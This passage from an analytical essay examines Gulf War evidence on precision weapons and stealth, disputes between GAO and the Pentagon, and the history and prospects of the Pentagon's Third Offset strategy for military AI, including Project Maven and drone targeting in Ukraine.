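The Air Force sent two E-8A JSTARS radar aircraft, both test models, which flew 49 sorties totaling more than 500 hours. They were most useful during Iraq's only ground offensive, an attack on the Saudi town of Khafji at the end of January. JSTARS tracked Iraqi vehicles moving behind the attack, and coalition aircraft struck them. Of all the operations in the war, this was the closest to what Assault Breaker was meant to do, though piloted aircraft made the attacks instead of missiles.

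The coalition never used Assault Breaker's integrated system in the Gulf War. It used some of the parts separately, alongside older weapons. None of the 32 ATACMS missiles the Army fired carried submunitions that could seek out tanks, and JSTARS could not yet guide missiles in flight.

F-111F crews destroyed tanks by dropping laser-guided bombs on individual vehicles, a practice known as "tank plinking". The coalition also dropped about 39,000 tons of unguided bombs on Iraqi ground forces in designated attack areas. Even so, CIA analysts estimated that more than 70 per cent of the tanks in three divisions of the Republican Guard, Iraq's best troops, were intact when the ground campaign began. Many later escaped across the Euphrates.

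The search for Iraq's mobile Scud missile launchers went worse. GAO found no confirmed kills from a concerted campaign against them. Mobile launchers were the kind of target a battle network most needed to find, and good weapons were of little use without their locations.

Pilots had similar trouble identifying tanks. From high altitude, and even from low altitude in haze or dust, they could not always tell a tank from a truck or see whether a tank had already been hit. In 1981, GAO had criticised the Assault Breaker tests for leaving out the problem of telling tanks from trucks.

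### Disputed claims about stealth and precision

In *Desert Storm and Deterrence*, an influential 1991 article in *Foreign Affairs*, Perry attributed the victory to a combination of intelligence sensors, precision guidance and systems for suppressing air defences, which together made the coalition's forces far more effective than their numbers alone would have made them. Van Atta and colleagues also treat stealth, precision strike and reconnaissance as a single new capability. Watts, who had worked on the Air Force's official survey of the air war, counts the close link between guided munitions and targeting networks among the war's major lessons.

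GAO agreed that the air campaign was highly successful but found that the Pentagon and manufacturers had overstated how well some weapons performed. The best-known dispute is over the F-117. The Pentagon had reported that 80 per cent of the aircraft's bombs hit their targets, while GAO estimated the chance of a hit at 41 to 60 per cent.

Much of the difference arises because the Pentagon calculated its rate from bombs dropped and GAO from planned strikes, only 75 per cent of which led to a bomb release. Multiplying the Pentagon's figure by that share gives GAO's upper estimate (0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60). The lower estimate reflects GAO's finding that about a third of the reported hits either lacked supporting evidence or conflicted with other data. As a share of bombs dropped, GAO's range is roughly 55 to 80 per cent. The Pentagon's figure is therefore possible, but only if one accepts all the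 doubtful hits.

Some more specific claims fared worse:

- Lockheed said that F-117s struck 37 important targets on the first night and caused Iraq's air defences to collapse. GAO found reported hits on only 21 of the 37, and Iraq's air defences did not shoot down markedly fewer aircraft until the fifth day.
- The Air Force contrasted a failed raid by 56 F-16s on the Baghdad nuclear research centre with a successful F-117 strike a few nights later. GAO found that F-117s returned on seven more nights and dropped another 66 bombs.
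- Texas Instruments advertised its newest laser-guided bomb with the phrase "one target, one bomb". In GAO's sample of 20 targets, crews dropped at least two on every target and four on average.

It is also hard to tell how much of the F-117's perfect survival record came from stealth and how much from darkness. The aircraft flew only at night and at medium altitude, which was safer for all aircraft. The non-stealthy F-111F, F-16 and A-10 each flew at least as many night strikes without a loss. Still, the record is consistent with stealth having worked well. The Air Force stopped sending large daylight formations of F-16s to central Baghdad after losing two on the third day of the war, while F-117s kept attacking heavily defended targets.

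In its formal reply to a draft of GAO's report in March 1996, the Pentagon partially agreed with all three recommendations, which were to improve sensors, improve bomb damage assessment and reconsider the mix of guided and unguided weapons. According to GAO, the Pentagon did not dispute the conclusions. It said that new weapons and studies already under way would correct the shortcomings, and that the sensors' limits were known before the war. GAO answered that the Pentagon and its contractors had not always fully acknowledged those limits to Congress.

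The public response was harsher. After GAO published a summary in July 1996, the Air & Space Forces Magazine editorial *GAO Launches a Dud* said it was "difficult to imagine worse military advice". Perry, by then Secretary of Defense, argued in January 1997 that GAO should have compared the number of targets destroyed, not the number of bombs dropped. Precision weapons also needed fewer flights, which put fewer crews at risk, and did less harm to civilians. He thought GAO had missed the benefit of combining them with stealth and good battlefield information.

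Perry's measure is better, but the records could not settle the matter because intelligence analysts had assessed the damage to only 41 per cent of the strategic targets in GAO's data, and several kinds of aircraft had often bombed the same target. A small sample of bridges allowed a cleaner comparison. Destroying a bridge took far fewer guided bombs than unguided ones, though the guided bombs cost substantially more in total. This supports Perry's claim about accuracy but leaves the question of cost open, because the price of the bombs excludes the extra flights needed to drop more unguided bombs and the added danger to crews.

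### Why the coalition won so easily

Even a complete record of hits would not fully explain the victory, because conditions strongly favoured the coalition. It had almost six months to prepare, and Iraq made little use of jamming or other countermeasures. The ground was flat and bare, and although the weather was the region's worst in 14 years, Europe would normally have been much cloudier. According to GAO, cloud historically lies at or below 3,000 feet 9 per cent of the time over Baghdad and 64 per cent over St Petersburg. Perry stressed that Iraq had mostly Soviet-made weapons, much like those the offset systems were designed to defeat. But he acknowledged that Iraqi forces were about equal in number to the coalition's, whereas the strategy was meant to overcome a disadvantage of three to one.

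In *Victory Misunderstood* (*International Security*, 1996), the defence analyst Stephen Biddle offered another explanation for why the coalition lost only about 240 of its 795,000 troops. He argued that advanced technology was decisive because the Iraqis made serious mistakes that skilled opponents could exploit. Technology alone could not, in his view, account for the low losses, because American Marines with older tanks also suffered very few.

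Biddle's main example was the battle of 73 Easting, in which American cavalry destroyed a larger Republican Guard force. The Iraqis had put their tanks behind piles of loose sand instead of digging them into the ground, and their outposts failed to give warning. American crews with thermal sights and powerful guns could see and destroy the tanks through blowing sand. Computer simulations suggested that American losses would have been much higher if the Iraqis had avoided these mistakes or if the Americans had lacked their advanced equipment.

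This argument also weakens the link between the victory and the offset strategy, because most of the technology that mattered at 73 Easting was not the technology of Assault Breaker. The tank guns fired unguided rounds, and Watts notes that American tank units still relied on aimed fire in 2007.

Thomas Keaney, and separately Thomas Mahnken and Watts, replied to Biddle in the same journal in 1997. They argued that he had given too little weight to the air campaign that came before the ground fighting. Biddle answered that many Republican Guard units had survived the bombing and still fought, so the bombing could not explain why they inflicted so few losses. The CIA's estimate of surviving tanks supports him on this point, though a count of tanks does not show how much the bombing had weakened their crews.

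Daryl Press, a political scientist, argued in *The Myth of Air Power in the Persian Gulf War and the Future of Warfare* (2001) that the air campaign had not decided the ground war. Iraqi commanders could still communicate with their forces, and Republican Guard units moved to meet the coalition's main attack. Press concluded that American ground forces were so much better than their opponents that they would have won a one-sided victory without the long bombardment.

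There is good evidence against the strongest form of this argument. GAO concluded that the air campaign had helped cause the collapse of Iraq's ability to resist. Control of the air also kept Iraqi reconnaissance aircraft from seeing the coalition army move west, and the battle of Khafji had shown how exposed Iraqi columns were when they moved. But GAO also found evidence that many Iraqi frontline troops had low morale and were prone to desert before the bombing started, so air power does not fully explain their collapse.

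## The Third Offset and the case for military AI

In the decades after the Gulf War, China and Russia built guided missiles, air defences and surveillance networks that could keep American forces at a distance. By 2014 some Pentagon leaders feared that the lead the United States had gained from the Second Offset was nearly gone. They used the history of that effort to argue that the country could regain its lead with artificial intelligence and autonomous machines.

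### How Hagel and Work told the story

Secretary of Defense Chuck Hagel announced a Defense Innovation Initiative on 15 November 2014, in a speech in California and in a memo described in AIP's *Defense Secretary Hagel Launches Defense Innovative Initiative* (2014). He expected it to develop into a "game-changing third 'offset' strategy". Hagel said that Brown and Perry had "shepherded their own offset strategy" and credited them with establishing the Long Range Research and Development Planning Program, in a passage quoted in part in the Heritage Foundation's *The Third Offset*. But that programme ended in 1975, two years before either man took office. Hagel's account made an offset look like something a Secretary and one capable official could start by themselves. Pentagon testimony to the Senate Armed Services Committee (2016) later correctly dated the programme to 1973.

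The main advocate of the Third Offset was Hagel's deputy, Robert Work, a retired Marine artillery officer. *A History of the Third Offset, 2014–2018* (Gentile, Shurkin et al., 2021) traces the label to a YouTube video that Work watched in 2014. In it Paul Kaminski, who had worked for Perry on stealth, described an "offset strategy" that the United States had used twice. Work then consulted Kaminski, Perry and Andrew Marshall.

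Gentile and colleagues wrote their history for the Pentagon's joint history office and relied heavily on interviews with participants. One participant, the senior intelligence official Stephanie O'Sullivan, said that the "myth" of the earlier offsets had helped Work give people permission to think differently. Gentile and colleagues treat the accuracy of Work's story as beside the point, which is reasonable in a study of how he persuaded the Pentagon, but accuracy matters much more if the story is used as evidence that a Third Offset would work.

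Greg Grant, Work's special assistant, told Manea (2025) in *Interview with Greg Grant* that Work chose the Cold War association deliberately. It recalled the last time the Pentagon had rallied to compete against a specific adversary, and Work wanted it to do so again after more than a decade of fighting insurgents. But Work was wary of branding the effort, and he later told the RAND researchers that Hagel's original name might have provoked less resistance.

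Work drew on Assault Breaker most fully in his 2016 speech on the Gulf War's anniversary, now in the Department of War's archive. He argued that the key to the Second Offset was the kind of battle network Assault Breaker had demonstrated, and that the Third Offset would add AI and autonomy to that network. He acknowledged that there was "some flubbing" in the tests, that the five tanks were stationary, and that the services had decided to field the parts separately. He said the demonstration had included the Pave Mover radar, although the final tests used a ground radar in its place. He also merged Ogarkov's two statements about reconnaissance-strike complexes and conventional weapons into one.

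### Five building blocks

Work had set out what this meant a year after Hagel's speech, at the same conference. The transcript, the Department of Defense's *Reagan Defense Forum*, gives five building blocks:

- Learning machines would respond to cyberattacks, jamming and very fast missiles, which leave people too little time to react.
- Human-machine collaboration would use computers to help people make better decisions. Work's example was the F-35 fighter, which combines data from many sensors and displays the result in the pilot's helmet.
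- Assisted human operations would give troops wearable electronics, combat apps and robots that could go first through a breach.
- Human-machine combat teaming would have crewed and uncrewed systems fight together.
- Autonomous weapons completed the list.

These would be linked in one network to form what Work called "the reconnaissance strike complex of the 21st Century". He was using the Soviet name for the American idea to describe its American successor.

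To support the second item, Work described a 2005 chess tournament in which two amateurs with three ordinary computers beat grandmasters and supercomputers. The analogy to war is weak because both chess players can see the whole board, whereas finding the enemy was the hardest part of Assault Breaker's task.

Work also relied on two studies with counterparts in the 1970s. He revived the 1973 planning programme under its old name and had it look twenty or thirty years ahead. Its task was to work out how the United States could fight a great power that had as many guided weapons and was fighting closer to its own territory. Two other Pentagon reviews covered shorter periods, and Work was reassured that the findings of all three agreed about 70 to 75 per cent of the time. But all three came from the same department in the same few years, so the agreement may have reflected shared assumptions.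 Work also complained that he could not copy the original method. In 1973 the Pentagon had brought in people from industry to run the panels, but by 2015 the rules on advisory committees required open meetings, and he said it would take 19 months to get a person approved.

The other study came from the Defense Science Board, which had recommended the Assault Breaker demonstration in 1976. Its summer study on autonomy convinced Work that AI was the right technology to pursue. He said all the members believed AI and autonomy had reached an inflection point but could not prove it. They were right about the pace of AI. But their study supported a direction for investment, whereas the 1976 board had named a radar, a missile and a target and recommended testing them together.

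### The money and Project Maven

Work gave AI a larger place in his speeches than the Pentagon gave it in the budget. According to Defense News' *Defense Department Budget 18B Over FYDP for Third Offset* (2016), the Pentagon requested $3.6 billion for the Third Offset in fiscal year 2017 and planned $18 billion over five years. The 2017 request was just 5 per cent of the Pentagon's research and development budget. The five-year plan included $3 billion for human-machine collaboration and teaming, $3 billion for undersea warfare, $3 billion for countering an enemy's long-range defences, and $1.7 billion for cyber and electronic warfare. AI may have had a part in all these areas, but human-machine collaboration and teaming, the category closest to Work's "big idea", was to get only a sixth of the money.

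Ashton Carter succeeded Hagel in 2015. With little time left in the Obama administration, he and Work favoured small projects. The Strategic Capabilities Office, which Carter had created in 2012 to find new uses for existing weapons, turned an air-defence missile into one that could hit ships. The office's budget grew from $125 million in 2014 to $530 million in 2016. Carter also opened an office in Silicon Valley, the Defense Innovation Unit Experimental, which could sign a contract with a technology company in about 60 days. Its second director, Raj Shah, told the RAND researchers that the technology mattered less than showing the Pentagon it could buy things differently.

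Greg Grant said that Work had learned this approach from Perry, who knew he could not simply order the Air Force to drop its plans in favour of guided munitions. But Perry also overrode the usual process with the F-117, pushing the aircraft into service as fast as the technology allowed.

The best-known AI project of the Third Offset, Project Maven, began late. Work set it up on 26 April 2017 as the Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team, to use machine learning to sort through drone video for the campaign against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria. Analysts could not keep up with the footage. BETA, Assault Breaker's companion project, had tried to solve a similar problem in the 1970s by combining sensor reports, but poor software held it back.

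Greg Grant said that most of the Pentagon's AI work before Maven was "hobby projects" with no real outcome. Officers found it hard to picture what AI could do for them, so Work wanted something that troops could use. Maven depended on commercial expertise, including Google's. In 2018 some Google employees protested against working on what they called the business of war, and the company became reluctant to continue. Gentile and colleagues call this a blow to a strategy that relied on civilian technology firms.

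### Why the name disappeared

Earlier Pentagon slogans had left many officials sceptical of the Third Offset. Work ran it through a quarterly panel of senior leaders and a working group called the Breakfast Club. According to Ylli Bajraktari, one of Work's aides, about a third of the group believed in the idea at first, a third were there under orders and a third were curious sceptics. As in the 1970s, the services feared that spending on new technology would leave them with fewer brigades, squadrons and ships.

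Work stayed on under President Trump until July 2017, but James Mattis, the new Secretary of Defense, saw the Third Offset as a way to obtain new capabilities, not as a strategy. The Congressional Research Service's *What Next for the Third Offset Strategy?* noted that Mattis did not use the term. Work's successor, Patrick Shanahan, chaired the senior panel only once, and it last met in mid-2018.

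Gentile and colleagues argue that the effort ended largely because it had succeeded. The 2018 National Defense Strategy treated China and Russia as strategic competitors and listed AI and autonomy among the most important technologies. Kathryn Harris, who had been Hagel's special assistant, also believed that the panel's one briefing for Shanahan, on Maven, led to the Pentagon's Joint AI Center. But most of the people who credited the Third Offset with this influence had worked on it, and Gentile and colleagues acknowledge they cannot show a direct link to the 2018 strategy. They also found that the Third Offset had not, in its short life, produced weapons that offset Chinese or Russian strengths. It achieved a change in what the Pentagon said it was preparing for, but it did not field a new weapon comparable to the F-117.

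### Machines that recognise targets

Automatic target recognition is the clearest technical link between Assault Breaker and present-day AI. Assault Breaker's submunitions searched for heat and attacked whatever matched a tank. In 1983 DARPA began a programme on automatic target recognition whose methods included neural networks, programs that learn patterns from examples. Maven applied machine learning to video but left the attack to people. In Ukraine, small drones now use AI for the last part of their flight, when jamming often cuts the radio link to the pilot. As Greg Grant described it to Manea, the pilot sees a target on the video feed and taps the screen. Software on the drone draws a box around the target, follows it and steers the drone into it. Ukrainian teams retrain the software every night on footage from that day's fighting. The newer software is far better at recognising objects,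 but it has less freedom in this arrangement because a person picks the individual vehicle, whereas the submunitions of 1982 chose their own targets within an area. These systems share a task but do not form one continuous line of development.

### How far the comparison with the 1970s holds

Perry's planners had a clear main task, which was to stop the second echelon before it could exploit a breakthrough, and they could test a weapon by seeing whether it hit a tank. Work pointed out in 2015 that the Second Offset had been built around one opponent, and he thought it a strength of the Third that its ideas would apply much more widely. His examples ranged from deterring China to analysing 90,000 social media posts a day from Islamic State. This breadth also meant that no single test could show whether the effort was working. Greg Grant focuses more narrowly on two problems, sinking a Chinese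 invasion fleet and stopping Russian tanks from overrunning the Baltic states, with both forces protected by strong defences. These problems resemble that of the 1970s, although they need different weapons in different places, and AI is only one possible part of the answer to either.

The source of the technology has also changed. According to CNA, a research organisation, the Pentagon paid for most of the technology behind the first two offsets, while commercial companies have developed almost all of the technology behind the third. *Technology strategy then and now* (2014), published by CNAS, the think tank Work had just left, had already warned that the United States no longer had unique access to new technology. Perry also depended on the microchip, which had a large civilian market, but he could hide stealth research from nearly everyone and decide how fast it went. No Pentagon official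 can do that with commercial AI, and the protest at Google showed that a supplier can withdraw. However, the Pentagon benefits from private investment that it could never have made itself.

China is also a much stronger competitor in electronics than the Soviet Union was. Matt Turpin, a Pentagon adviser at the time, gave the RAND researchers the example of Teddy Ruxpin, a talking toy bear of the 1980s. He said the United States blocked its export to the Soviet Union because Soviet engineers might have learned from its electronics. By the mid-2010s, Chinese firms would have been supplying those parts. Turpin thought that pulling ahead was "nearly impossible if the Chinese were in the car with us". This difference probably weakens the precedent most, because Perry had justified the offset strategy to Congress by promising to move the competition to an area of lasting American advantage.

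Work said in 2016 that the Second Offset had given the United States a 40-year advantage, but he did not promise that a lead in AI would last as long. James Hasik, a professor at the Pentagon's National Defense University, reported in *Beyond the Third Offset* (2018) that Work admitted a long-term lead would be much harder to sustain in this century than in the last. Hasik explained that China and Russia were not closed societies like those of the Cold War, and that they could obtain the same commercial technology as American firms.

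Two countries with similar AI models can still have unequal forces in the field, because an army also needs sensors, weapons, secure links and trained people before it can use a model, and putting these in place takes years. Work observed that in the Gulf War, fifteen years after the date he gave for the start of the Second Offset, more American bass fishermen than troops had GPS receivers. This delay is little reassurance to the United States, because if both sides can obtain similar models, the advantage goes to whichever side fields them faster, and the Air Force took almost fifteen years to field Skeet.

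Work had considered this problem. He conceded in 2015 that any advantage would be temporary, and Breaking Defense reported him telling an audience around that time that he was "okay with" fast followers "as long as we're a fast leader". He also argued that authoritarian rivals would have to change their armed forces, and eventually their societies, to copy American methods, and that this would make war less likely. He offered no evidence for that hope. China and Russia had already copied much of the Second Offset without becoming less of a concern to the Pentagon, which was why Work wanted a third. His first answer, staying ahead of fast followers, is better, but it requires the Pentagon to keep adopting new technology quickly, which it failed to do with Assault Breaker.

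### Hasik's objection and the evidence from Ukraine

Hasik thought the plan lacked something more basic, a theory of victory. He argued that a good strategy needs one to explain how the chosen means would defeat the enemy with acceptable losses. He did not see why AI would necessarily make up for China's numbers or the width of the Pacific. He also found that little had been done on new organisations and ways of fighting, though Work often said these mattered as much as technology.

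Hasik also warned that the offset might work against the United States. Its forces depend on ports, air bases, aircraft carriers and large stores of supplies, all of which are good targets for intelligent weapons if China has them too. He compared this with HMS *Dreadnought*, the British battleship of 1906, which made every older battleship obsolete, including Britain's own, and so gave Germany some hope of catching up. His alternative was a distant blockade of China's sea trade, which would need no new technology.

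Hasik accepted that the Second Offset had bet successfully on immature technology, so he was not arguing that the Pentagon should wait until AI was proven. Greg Grant replies to such critics that the Third Offset was "a competitive strategy, not a military strategy", meant to make the Pentagon look for an advantage. He asks what outnumbered forces could rely on other than better technology. This is a fair defence of the effort, but in making it Grant largely concedes Hasik's point, because Perry's team already had a particular way of stopping an attack in mind, while Work was asking the services to come up with one.

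In 2025 Greg Grant was still using the precedent, this time to argue for cheap autonomous weapons in large numbers. He had spent two years visiting Ukrainian units and expected the war in Ukraine to change armies as the 1973 Middle East war had. He said hypersonic missiles were too expensive to buy in quantity and that only low-cost systems could provide "precision at scale". He pointed to the US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, autonomous aircraft that build on earlier DARPA experiments. He thought the Army had been slow to accept autonomy.

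His evidence from Ukraine supports the idea behind Assault Breaker better than it supports a lasting American lead. Small drones now stop armoured attacks within tens of kilometres of the front, and by his account drones and the mines they drop destroy 90 per cent of vehicles. This is close to what DARPA wanted to do to Soviet columns, though at shorter range and with drone pilots choosing the targets. But Russia also has capable drone units, and Greg Grant says any force that gathers for an attack is likely to be seen and hit within minutes. American forces that massed would face the same danger, much as Hasik had warned.
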